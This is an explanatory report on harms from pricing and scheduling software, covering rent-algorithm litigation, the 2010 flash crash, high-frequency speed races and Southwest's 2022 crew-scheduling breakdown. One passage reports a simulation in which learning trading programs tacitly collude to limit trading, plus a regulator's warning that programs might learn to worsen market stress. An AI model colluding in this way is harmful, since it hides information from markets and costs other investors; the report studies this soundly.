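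Their argument rests on a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*. Tenants arrive at random and stay for an uncertain time. The landlords set rents in one of three ways: each knows only how full its own building is, all know how full every building is, or they maximize their joint profit.

In this model, sharing occupancy data makes landlords compete harder. A landlord who doesn't know whether the neighboring building is full has to choose a rent that works reasonably well either way. One who knows can charge more when that building is full and less when it has vacancies. If both landlords do this, they compete hardest for tenants whenever both have space, and average rents fall.

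In the model, landlords also gain little from coordinating when most apartments are full, because a building with no vacancies can't take a competitor's tenants and so already puts little pressure on the competitor's rent. Average US apartment occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026. According to Doane and colleagues, better forecasts also lower rents, because a landlord who is more certain about future demand has less reason to keep an apartment empty in the hope of a higher rent.

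The argument about full buildings plausibly explains why an overcharge would be small, but it doesn't show that there was none. The claim that shared data lowers rents is harder to reconcile with the evidence. If that were the main effect, neighborhoods with more users of the same program should have had lower rents and fewer empty apartments, but Calder-Wang and Kim found the opposite. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because in some other models, firms with limited capacity earn more when they share information about their capacity, even without colluding.

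Doane and colleagues also contrast the 1.5% increase with the rise in margins at German fuel stations, but the 1.5% is a share of the whole rent rather than of the markup. By Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates, a typical building's markup is about 31% of its rent, so the increase is about 5% of the markup, which is still much smaller than the German effect. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

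In the preliminary draft *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to identify rents higher than any information sharing could explain without collusion.

### Why courts ask about agreement

A court can avoid this debate because US law does not prohibit high rents. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A landlord may charge whatever tenants will pay, and may raise the rent because a neighboring landlord did. If courts punished high prices when there was no agreement, they would have to decide what the right price was or order companies to ignore what their competitors charge.

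Since a Supreme Court decision in 2007, a complaint has needed facts that make an agreement plausible. Prices that move together are not enough. What happens next depends on the kind of agreement:

| Situation | What the court asks | Does it matter whether prices rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors agree to align their prices | Did they agree? If so, the agreement is "per se" illegal, whatever its effect | Not for a violation, but customers who want compensation must show a loss |
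| Competitors agree to share data, or a seller signs a contract with a vendor | Did the agreement harm competition, and did its benefits outweigh the harm? | Usually, as evidence of harm |
| Competitors independently choose the same software | Nothing further, unless an agreement restrained trade | No |

Lawyers therefore look mainly for contracts, emails and records of who shared which data with whom. The complaint against RealPage quotes one of its vice presidents saying that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". The quote is useful evidence of what the company intended, but it is little help in estimating what rents would otherwise have been. A court can find an illegal agreement without that estimate. Economists can also measure overcharges that no agreement explains.

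### The Las Vegas hotels

A hotel-pricing case showed how much the agreement matters. Guests sued several Las Vegas casino hotels and Cendyn, whose software recommended room rates to the hotels. They also sued the Rainmaker Group, which had sold LRO to RealPage.

*Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (Inside Class Actions, 2025) describes the guests' two theories. They argued that the hotels had conspired with each other to charge the recommended rates, and that each hotel's license for the software was itself an agreement that restrained trade. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed both theories.

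In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, upheld the dismissal. Bea (2025), writing for the court in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, said that competing hotels' independent purchases of licenses for the same kind of advice did not by themselves give the guests a claim under Section 1. The law requires "a causal link between a contested agreement and an anticompetitive restraint of trade", as quoted in MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed* (2025), and the licenses imposed no such restraint. The full court declined to reconsider in December 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in April 2026, as Law360 reported.

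When judges decide whether to dismiss a case, they assume that the facts in the complaint are true. The court therefore assumed that room rates had risen and did not decide whether the software had raised them. The guests lost because the licenses were not an illegal restraint of trade, even if the guests had overpaid. A case in which a vendor pools competitors' confidential data, as the government accused RealPage of doing, could end differently.

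### RealPage's settlements

In November 2025 the government settled with RealPage. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms, which match the main accusations closely:

| Accusation | What RealPage agreed to |
|---|---|
| Competitors' current data influenced each recommended rent | When calculating a rent, the software may use only the owner's own data and public data, with two narrow exceptions |
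| Competitors' private data trained the models | Training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Rents could go above the market range but not below it | The limits must be equal in both directions, and each landlord sets them |
| Rejecting a rent was harder than accepting it | RealPage may not impede rejections |
| Competing landlords discussed prices at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not hold or encourage such discussions |

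Under the settlement, a monitor will check on RealPage for three years, and the government may inspect its code. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the government how much owner-entered data the software may still use to calculate rents, and why any use of competitors' data fits the settlement's aims. Doane and colleagues have the opposite concern, that the limits on data will stop landlords from competing over each other's vacancies.

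RealPage settled with the government without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. The government said that settling avoided "the time, expense, and uncertainty of a full trial", though a trial might have established whether the accusations were true. Renters who sue RealPage can't use the settlement as proof that the company broke the law. The government has continued to settle with landlords, including Willow Bridge, the subject of the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July.

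The renters' own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords ended similarly. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The court found the settlements fair and adequate but did not rule on the rents themselves. The sum equals about three and a half months of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019, or about a tenth of the council's figure for 2023. That doesn't show which estimate is more accurate, because each side also had to consider its chance of losing and the cost of continuing the case.

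The attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and court orders in their cases against RealPage and landlords, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. They cannot seek compensation for their residents, because the private settlements already cover those claims. That removes one reason to calculate what renters lost. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has canceled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial.

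### Two courts on Yardi

Yardi, a smaller competitor of RealPage, has fought lawsuits over its rent-setting software, now called Revenue IQ, with different results in two courts.

In the California case *Mach v. Yardi*, renters accused Yardi and its clients of using the software to exchange confidential data and inflate rents. On October 6, 2025, a state judge ruled for Yardi without a trial. According to Inside Class Actions, this was the first algorithmic price-fixing case decided on the evidence, and the judge relied on "critical" material that Yardi had handed over. Koenig (2025) reports in *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit* that, according to Yardi's lawyers, the ruling was also the first to reject such claims by examining the source code itself. Yardi (2025) says the ruling confirmed that the program does not and cannot use any client's confidential prices to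 recommend rents to others.

In December 2024, Judge Robert Lasnik allowed the federal case in Washington State, *Duffy v. Yardi*, to proceed, according to A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024). *Federal judge in Washington applies per se treatment for algorithmic pricefixing claims*, by Holt, Steinhauer and colleagues, explains that he also treated the alleged scheme as per se illegal. The renters might therefore win without proving that the software raised rents.

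Yardi asked for a ruling without a trial here too, but in October 2026 the court largely refused. Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit* reports that the renters can now demand evidence from landlords. The court wants more facts before it decides and has not ruled that the renters are right. The landlords' evidence could matter even if the California judge read the code correctly, because code can't show what landlords told each other or why they chose the software.

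The California ruling appears to be the only one so far to decide such a case on its merits. It depended on whether the program used competitors' confidential data, so the judge did not need to decide whether rents had risen. Doane and colleagues write in their summary of the RealPage litigation that whether algorithmic pricing raised rents "remains unanswered".

### New laws on pricing software

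McQuade (2025) argues in the Iowa Law Review that current antitrust law does not deal adequately with schemes like RealPage's, and that new laws should target their defining features. New laws have since taken effect in California and New York, with different approaches.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, still focuses on agreement but makes it easier to start a case. A complaint under the state's antitrust law now only has to make an agreement plausible, and doesn't need facts that tend to rule out each company having acted independently. The law also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt a price recommended by a "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The renters in *Mach* would probably have lost anyway, because their problem was the evidence, not the complaint. The law's rules on common algorithms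 also wouldn't cover a program like Amazon's Nessie, which only one company used.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rental housing and goes further. It covers software that collects data on rents, supply or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents by following such recommendations breaks the law, and a company that supplies the software can break it too. The state therefore doesn't have to produce a phone call or email in which landlords agreed to anything, or show that rents rose, so a court could enforce the law for years without measuring the harm. RealPage is challenging the law on constitutional grounds.

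## Trading programs: the crash of 6 May 2010 and the cost of speed races

Rent-setting software can be in use for years before anyone investigates it, but a stock market crash gets attention the same day. In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Within five months, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US share and futures markets, published a joint report that attributed a leading role in the crash to a trading program.

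Trading programs also cause a much smaller loss that recurs throughout every trading day. They race each other to trade at prices that are already out of date, and other investors bear the cost. This loss became visible only when a regulator obtained an exchange's internal records, because no single event had exposed it and ordinary market data doesn't show it.

### The official account of the crash

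MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the joint report's summary. Traders were nervous that day about Greece's debts, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The report doesn't name the company, but it was Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. It used an execution program, which splits a large order into many small ones. The program followed one rule:

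target rate of selling = 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute

The rule set no lowest price and no minimum time. The company had sold at least as many contracts once in the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on 6 May.

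A volume rule increases sales when trading is heavy, on the assumption that the market can absorb more, which can be wrong. Suppose a program's sales target is 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the target for the next is 1,800. If a few fast firms then pass the same contracts back and forth, volume may double to 40,000, which raises the target to 3,600 even though nobody new wants to buy.

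In rough outline, according to the report, the first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and seldom hold much for long, and these firms soon began selling what they had bought.

| Time in New York | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up a net 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The price falls about 3% |
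| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange halts trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |

Just before the halt, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 or so as prices rose again.

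A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused automatically after a sharp fall. Some of those firms then withdrew from the market altogether, and sell orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent, then returned to nearly $40 a few minutes later. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

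The exchanges canceled those trades but let the less extreme ones stand. Someone whose automatic order sold a share at half its earlier price therefore took the loss, and the buyer kept the gain. Such cases were unusual, since over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The main indices closed about 3% down, so anyone who checks only the closing prices sees an ordinary bad day.

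The report's first lesson was that a program carrying out one large sale in an already strained market can make prices swing violently, particularly if it doesn't take price into account. MarketWatch's headline reduced this to blaming an algorithm. On the day the report was released, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that "there was no one culprit". The report's summary supports Chilton's view better than the headline's, because it also describes a nervous market, a shortage of buyers and the reactions of many other programs.

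The execution program was also very simple. It tracked a target and did not maximize anything, so it counts as an optimizer only in a loose sense. Its owner chose the rule it followed and could have chosen one with a price limit.

### How large the order was

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, objected to the emphasis on one customer's order. It called the sales legitimate hedging, said its markets had worked properly, and pointed out that more than half of the order went through while prices were rising (CME Group, 2010). Waddell & Reed had already defended itself in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. It said its trades made up 1% of the day's volume and that it believed it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off.

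The order looks trivial or enormous depending on what it is compared with, though nobody disputes the number of contracts. The first three figures below are CME Group's, and the last two follow from numbers in the joint report. "Fundamental" traders were building up or reducing a position rather than trading back and forth.

| Comparison | Waddell & Reed's share |
|---|---|
| All E-minis traded that day | 1.3% |
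| All E-minis traded while the program was running | Less than 9% |
| E-mini sales in the steepest 3½ minutes | Less than 5% |
| Net sales by fundamental sellers, 2:32 to 2:45 | Up to 44% |
| The amount by which those sales exceeded fundamental buyers' purchases | More than 100% |

The first figure understates the program's role. A contract that fast traders pass around ten times adds ten to the day's volume, but the pressure on the price eases only when someone is willing to keep the contract. Fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, and the program alone sold 35,000. Subtracting its sales would therefore remove the whole excess, but this calculation overstates the program's importance, because some of the buyers came only after prices had dropped and because they had. None of the five figures measures the share of the crash attributable to the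 program.

During the steepest 3½ minutes, the program's share of trading volume was well under its 9% target, which weakens the simplest version of the story, in which the program flooded the market near the bottom. The share was probably low because the target was based on the previous minute's volume. When volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. If the program did most of its damage before those 3½ minutes, it did so by using up other traders' willingness to buy.

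### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before it, using codes that identified the account on each side. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees, contractors or, in one case, both. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that traded all day but kept their holdings small. They classified the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers, based only on each account's behavior before the crash.

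On the earlier days, about 15 High Frequency Traders accounted for a third of all trading. Over the four days, their combined holdings never went above roughly 4,000 contracts, nor the Market Makers' above 1,500. Neither group could have absorbed an excess of 30,000 contracts without changing how it operated.

To find out whether the fast traders did change, the economists fitted an equation to each second of trading:

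Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here y is the group's holdings, p is the price and Δ means the change over one second. The β weights measure how the group's buying and selling moved with the price over the current second and the previous 20, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The economists then allowed every weight to take a different value during the crash. While prices were falling, only one weight differed significantly for High Frequency Traders, compared with several for Market Makers.

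The falling phase lasted 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in the fast traders' behavior, though it found one among the Market Makers. The equation describes how holdings and prices moved together, and the economists don't claim that it shows which caused which.

A trading program can do harm without changing its behavior. One that sells whenever its holdings approach a limit causes little trouble on a quiet day, when others are ready to buy. On May 6, fundamental traders were selling about 15 times as much as in the same minutes of the previous three days, and an identical program added to the pressure. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse.

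The joint report relied partly on a preliminary version of the research by Kirilenko and colleagues, so its agreement with them about the fast traders is not independent confirmation.

### A second program and a prosecution

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. CFTC (2015) alleged that he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of canceling them, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand.

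Sarao also used a program. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how the program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer. It moved the orders whenever the market moved, so they stayed visible but almost never traded. On May 6 it ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all E-minis on offer.

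The program's orders disappeared at 2:40 New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. If withdrawing these offers to sell had any effect, it should have eased the downward pressure on the price. Sarao's orders could still have done harm earlier by discouraging buyers, and he had also placed other spoof orders.

In 2016 Sarao agreed to pay $38.6 million and pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He admitted the findings in the court's order, including that his actions contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. The order links that imbalance to a loss of liquidity, and the loss of liquidity, "in conjunction with other market events", to the crash. It does not quantify any of these links. Sarao's admission is good evidence of what he did, but he had no special knowledge of how other traders' programs had reacted.

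He originally faced 22 charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), the judge gave him a year of home detention because he had helped the government catch other market cheats. He had already spent four months in a London jail.

After the arrest, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the joint report, whose account of the crash starts with an order in the futures market.

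### Testing the explanations against the full order book

Kirilenko and colleagues could not examine Sarao's untraded orders because they had records only of completed trades. A 2016 draft by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, with the same short title, *The Flash Crash*, used every change to the visible E-mini order book, timed to the millisecond, along with stock market data.

In the hour before the crash, sell orders piled up well above the market price, as the case against Sarao would suggest. But the three researchers found that, on a sample of days, such distant orders had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that he could not have foreseen it. The joint report's explanation, a nervous market plus Waddell & Reed's order, fitted their data better.

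They also compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, when the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices that afternoon followed a path similar to that of May 6, but without the sudden plunge and rebound, so heavy message traffic alone doesn't produce a crash.

Aldrich and colleagues found a second possible reason for the recovery. As the crash began, published reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterward. The five-second halt had also ended shortly before, so traders may have returned because of the halt, because they could now tell which prices were out of date, or both. The joint report did not consider data delays a primary cause of the crash, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observation preliminary.

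Another explanation is that the link between the futures and stock markets broke down. Traders normally buy E-minis when they are cheap compared with the underlying shares and sell the shares at the same time, which spreads the selling pressure over both markets. *The Flash Crash* by Menkveld and Yueshen, a third paper with that title, presents suggestive evidence that this link failed. A large seller in the futures market then had to rely on the few buyers there. This can be very expensive for the seller, so Waddell & Reed's program may have harmed the firm's own clients.

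More detailed records did help, mainly by weakening the case against Sarao. But an order book shows what each program did, not the rule it followed. Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers lacked the specifications of the programs active that day and could not rerun the day. The researchers could not rule out that some of those programs watched for large orders far from the market price and that Sarao's orders drove them away.

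### Racing for an out-of-date price

The continuous loss arises because modern exchanges handle orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a firm offers to sell shares in London at £10.00. Share index futures then jump in Chicago, and every fast firm's program calculates that the London shares are now worth £10.02. The seller tries to cancel its offer while rivals send orders to buy at £10.00. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains 2p a share at the seller's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

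Everyone in this example saw the same public news. Even if all the firms react at the same instant with the same equipment, the exchange has to put one message first. Firms therefore keep paying for faster connections, including microwave links between cities. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma because each firm has to buy speed to protect itself, but they would all save money if none did. Firms that expect to lose some races also quote slightly worse prices to everyone, so a pension fund that never races pays part of the cost.

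Ordinary market data don't show the races because they list only changes to the order book, such as new offers, cancellations and trades. They leave out the buyer who arrives too late and the seller who tries to cancel an offer that somebody has just accepted, so the trade at £10.00 looks like any other. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing the winner of a race but not the losers.

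### How failed orders revealed the races

The exchange also records the losers, because it has to tell them that their attempts failed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to get these messages from the London Stock Exchange. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest British companies on 43 trading days in 2015. A single clock, placed where messages enter the exchange's network, recorded when each one arrived, to a fraction of a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

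Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, counted a race when at least two participants acted almost simultaneously on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Either all of them were trying to trade, or some were trying to trade and others to cancel orders.

Each of the 100 largest shares had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and the races made up 22% of trading in those shares. The winner usually led by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's because of small random delays inside the exchange.

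The economists valued each race by comparing its price with the market price shortly afterward. An average win was worth around £2, which at 537 races a day comes to roughly £1,100 a day for each large company's shares. In about a fifth of races, the winning trade was losing money within a second. Six firms won 82% of the races. They also lost the most races, because they took part in nearly all of them.

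Researchers could learn more from order records about speed races than about the flash crash, because the races happened many thousands of times and researchers could calculate the winners' profits from prices without knowing anything about the code. Explaining the crash, a single event, required knowing how dozens of programs would have acted in different circumstances.

### From £2 a race to $5 billion a year

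Aquilina and colleagues divided the profits from races by the value of all trading to get their figure of 0.42 basis points, or 42 pence on £10,000. Dividing by only the trading outside races gives 0.53 basis points. Investors in the sample paid just over 3 basis points to trade immediately, a cost known as the effective spread. The economists therefore calculate that trading would cost 17% less in a market without races.

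Such a market could still use fast programs. In the design they favor, called frequent batch auctions, the exchange collects orders for a very short time and then matches them together, so arriving a few microseconds early brings no advantage.

The economists estimate the total at about £60 million a year for the whole UK stock market and around $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, mostly because they tried different limits, from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, they put the total at $7 billion.

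The world figure is more than 50 times the British one, so most of it rests on the assumption that races cost about the same share of trading elsewhere. In the London data, daily trading volume explains about 81% of the variation in daily race profits, but that relationship was measured on one exchange over nine weeks and may not hold on exchanges with different rules, fees and competitors. In the United States, the same company's stock trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so there are more chances for a price to be out of date on one of them. The American cost per trade could therefore be higher than the British one, while countries with few fast traders could have lower costs.

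The range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion doesn't include this uncertainty, because it comes from changing the definition of a race and not from measuring races in other countries. The total also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races take place.

The 17% saving also needs caution, because it assumes that firms would pass on what they no longer lose in races and that a new market design would not add costs of its own. Electronic markets have made trading cheaper than it was on the human trading floors of the 1990s. As with the airline forecasts that Dar tested, the software looks beneficial compared with having none, although it looks costly compared with a better version. Aquilina and colleagues think that households needn't worry about the races when saving for retirement, but the cost matters to large investors.

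Regulators in several countries have investigated high-frequency trading but haven't agreed on what to do about it. Outsiders still can't repeat the London study with public data from CME, the exchange at the center of the flash crash. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found orders reaching CME's computers within microseconds of each other and treats races as the leading explanation, but the public feed doesn't include the failed attempts needed to confirm this.

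### Programs that learn to trade

Waddell & Reed's program followed a rule that a person had written. Newer programs can learn their own rules by trial and error, like the Q-learning programs in the simulated markets for goods. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests such programs in a simulated financial market. Each program had information about an asset's true value and could profit by trading on it. Heavy trading moves the price toward that value and uses up the profit, so the programs earn most as a group if they all limit their trading.

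The programs learned to hold back without communicating, in two ways. In some markets, they treated an unusual price movement as a sign that somebody had traded too heavily, and responded by trading heavily for a while. In markets with more random trading, they held back because they learned badly. A program that tried heavy trading and had bad luck gave it up, and didn't discover that heavy trading would usually have been profitable.

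Other investors lose in both cases, because prices contain less information about what assets are worth. The loss would be even harder to find than a speed race, since a program that trades too little leaves no failed orders. An exchange's records would show cautious trading, which also has many innocent explanations.

These results show that the harm is possible in a model, but evidence from a real market is missing. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned of a related possibility, that trading programs might learn that they profit from market stress and act in ways that make it more likely. It did not report a case in which this had happened.

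## Crew-scheduling software in two airline breakdowns

Airlines use optimizers to assign pilots and flight attendants to flights, as well as to sell seats. Crew rosters failed at Southwest Airlines in December 2022 and at IndiGo, India's largest airline, in December 2025, and regulators investigated both breakdowns. Southwest mainly had trouble repairing its roster after a storm disrupted it, while IndiGo seems to have started with a roster that had too little slack.

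### Planning a roster and repairing one

Once an airline has decided which flights to operate, it groups them into pairings, which are sequences of flights that one crew can legally work before returning to its home base. A planning program compares a huge number of possible pairings and looks for the cheapest set that covers the schedule:

minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ, with every flight in exactly one chosen pairing

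Each x is 1 if the airline uses that pairing and 0 if it doesn't. Each c is the pairing's cost, including pay, hotels and deadheading (flying crew members as passengers to where they are needed). In a later step, the airline assigns the pairings to individual crew members and keeps some crews in reserve.

This formula doesn't reward slack, so the program will trim it unless its users set a minimum wait between flights or add a cost for the risk of delay. At the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023), the passenger advocate Paul Hudson testified that the US government sets no minimum for reserves and that airlines save money by running short of them. The software supplier FICO makes a sales claim in *How Southwest Airlines ranked #1 in customer satisfaction while staying consistently profitable?* that optimization saves Southwest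 more than $39 million a year, a figure that covers more than crews.

Repairing a roster after a disruption is a different problem from planning one. A planning program can run for hours on complete data, weeks before the first flight. In a repair, schedulers need an answer within minutes, some crews have nearly reached their legal limit on working hours, and each new cancellation changes the problem. The repair program's answers are also useless without up-to-date data on where every crew member is.

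Imagine an airline whose crews each work three-day pairings with four flights a day. It keeps two spare crews at $4,000 a day each, so removing them saves $8,000 a day. Then a storm cancels the first flight of two crews. They are stuck at home, while the other 11 flights in each pairing start elsewhere. If there are enough planes and the spare crews are in the right place, the results are:

| What happens after the storm | Canceled flights |
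|---|---|
| Two spare crews take over | 2 |
| No spare crews, but the stranded crews rejoin their pairings the next morning | 8 |
| No spare crews, and nobody reassigns the stranded crews | 24 |

Without the spare crews, the same storm can cancel twelve times as many flights. If each cancellation costs the airline $20,000, the 22 extra ones cost $440,000, which is what the airline saves in 55 days by not having spare crews. An airline that expects such storms less often than every 55 days would make more money without them. Its passengers could still be worse off, because the $20,000 doesn't include their ruined holidays or missed work.

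Spare crews help much less in a big storm. If ten crews are stranded, two spare crews cut cancellations only from 120 to 98, but getting all ten back to their pairings by the next morning cuts them to 40.

### How Southwest lost track of its crews

Winter Storm Elliott hit Southwest on December 21, 2022. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, says in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that Southwest had to cancel almost every flight in Denver and at Chicago Midway for about a day and a half each. These were its two largest airports, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Many of those crews couldn't start their three-day pairings, which left later flights in other cities without crews.

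Southwest reassigned crews with SkySolver, a program made by GE Digital. SkySolver could not find a crew new work until the crew's record included any flights Southwest had already canceled. As the storm moved east, Southwest kept canceling flights shortly before departure, and its schedulers could not update the records fast enough. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports Watterson's explanation that SkySolver was very good at planning future changes but could not record past ones. Schedulers had to match crews with planes by hand, so they fell further behind, and more flights lost their crews.

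On December 26 Southwest decided to cut its schedule by about two-thirds for three days, which gave it time to move crews and planes back into position. It returned to a normal schedule on December 30.

Travel Weekly counts 16,700 Southwest cancellations between December 21 and 31, of which more than 13,000 came from December 24 to 29, when the storm was over. The 13,000 are not a good estimate of how many cancellations the software caused. According to Southwest Airlines (2023), the airline reduced its schedule from a holiday peak of about 4,000 flights a day to 1,500 during the three-day reset, so it canceled roughly 7,500 of those flights deliberately. Better software might have made the reset unnecessary. But Southwest also had frozen ground equipment, too little deicing capacity and poor communication between departments, which would have caused some of the later cancellations with any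 software.

### Three accounts of SkySolver

Southwest's managers described the software's role in different ways. At the Senate hearing, Watterson said it "had a particular fault" but that the root cause was the airline's poor preparation for winter. According to CIO Dive, he had earlier called the loss of automated crew scheduling "the last domino to fall". WSVN's *Southwest Airlines is testing a software fix* quotes the chief executive, Bob Jordan, as saying that the software "generally worked as designed" and had trouble only with "solving past problems". GE Digital likewise told The Columbian that its tool "performed as designed throughout the event".

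These statements don't contradict each other, because a program can meet its specification and still lack a function that its owner turns out to need. Whether that makes it defective depends on what the maker promised. GE Aerospace's *Network Operations Crew Optimization* advertises the tool for "small- and large-scale disruptions". But the example in another GE Aerospace brochure, *Network Operations* (2024), is an airport closure that affects 200 flights, whereas Southwest canceled thousands. The brochures may also describe a later version of the software than the one Southwest used.

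The president of the pilots' union, Murray (2023), blamed Southwest in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, telling senators that other airlines had used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble and that Southwest's scheduling practices were outdated. Southwest rerouted planes and passengers with a separate program, called the Baker, which took little account of crews. It then used SkySolver to look for pilots and flight attendants separately. The Baker could therefore produce a sensible plan for the planes for which SkySolver could not find crews. An engineer who tested each program alone might have found nothing wrong with either.

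The comparison with other airlines is useful, but it doesn't rule out SkySolver as a cause. Those airlines canceled far fewer flights, so their schedulers probably never had such a backlog. Southwest reported that GE had also provided its fix, a new function, to other airlines, which is evidence that the gap wasn't unique to Southwest. The union also had an interest in the argument, because it was demanding scheduling technology in contract negotiations.

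The union and the managers agreed that Southwest had enough pilots. Murray estimated that 1,000 to 2,500 of them traveled as passengers on each day of the breakdown, and counted 517 flights that Southwest flew empty to reposition planes. The most direct evidence of cost-cutting is Murray's claim that managers used up reserve pilots before offering overtime to volunteers, because reserves were cheaper. Otherwise, the breakdown seems to have come more from Southwest's inability to use its spare capacity than from a lack of it.

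Southwest hired the consulting firm Oliver Wyman to help with its own post-mortem, which identified three root causes: poor winter preparation, waves of late cancellations and poor communication between teams. The crew-scheduling software, SkySolver, is not named in these headings, but the second cause includes the slow manual work schedulers did once the software could no longer help. The action plan also includes an upgrade to SkySolver, which Watterson had told senators on February 9, 2023 would go live the next day. Rerunning the December records through the upgraded program might have shown how many cancellations the missing function caused, but Southwest's published summary contains no such estimate.

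### What the US regulator decided

The Department of Transportation investigated how Southwest had treated its passengers and whether it had sold an unrealistic schedule. In December 2023 it announced a $140 million penalty, in U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). It put the damage at 16,900 canceled flights and more than two million stranded passengers. (The settlement order gives 16,900 as the number of flights canceled or significantly delayed.)

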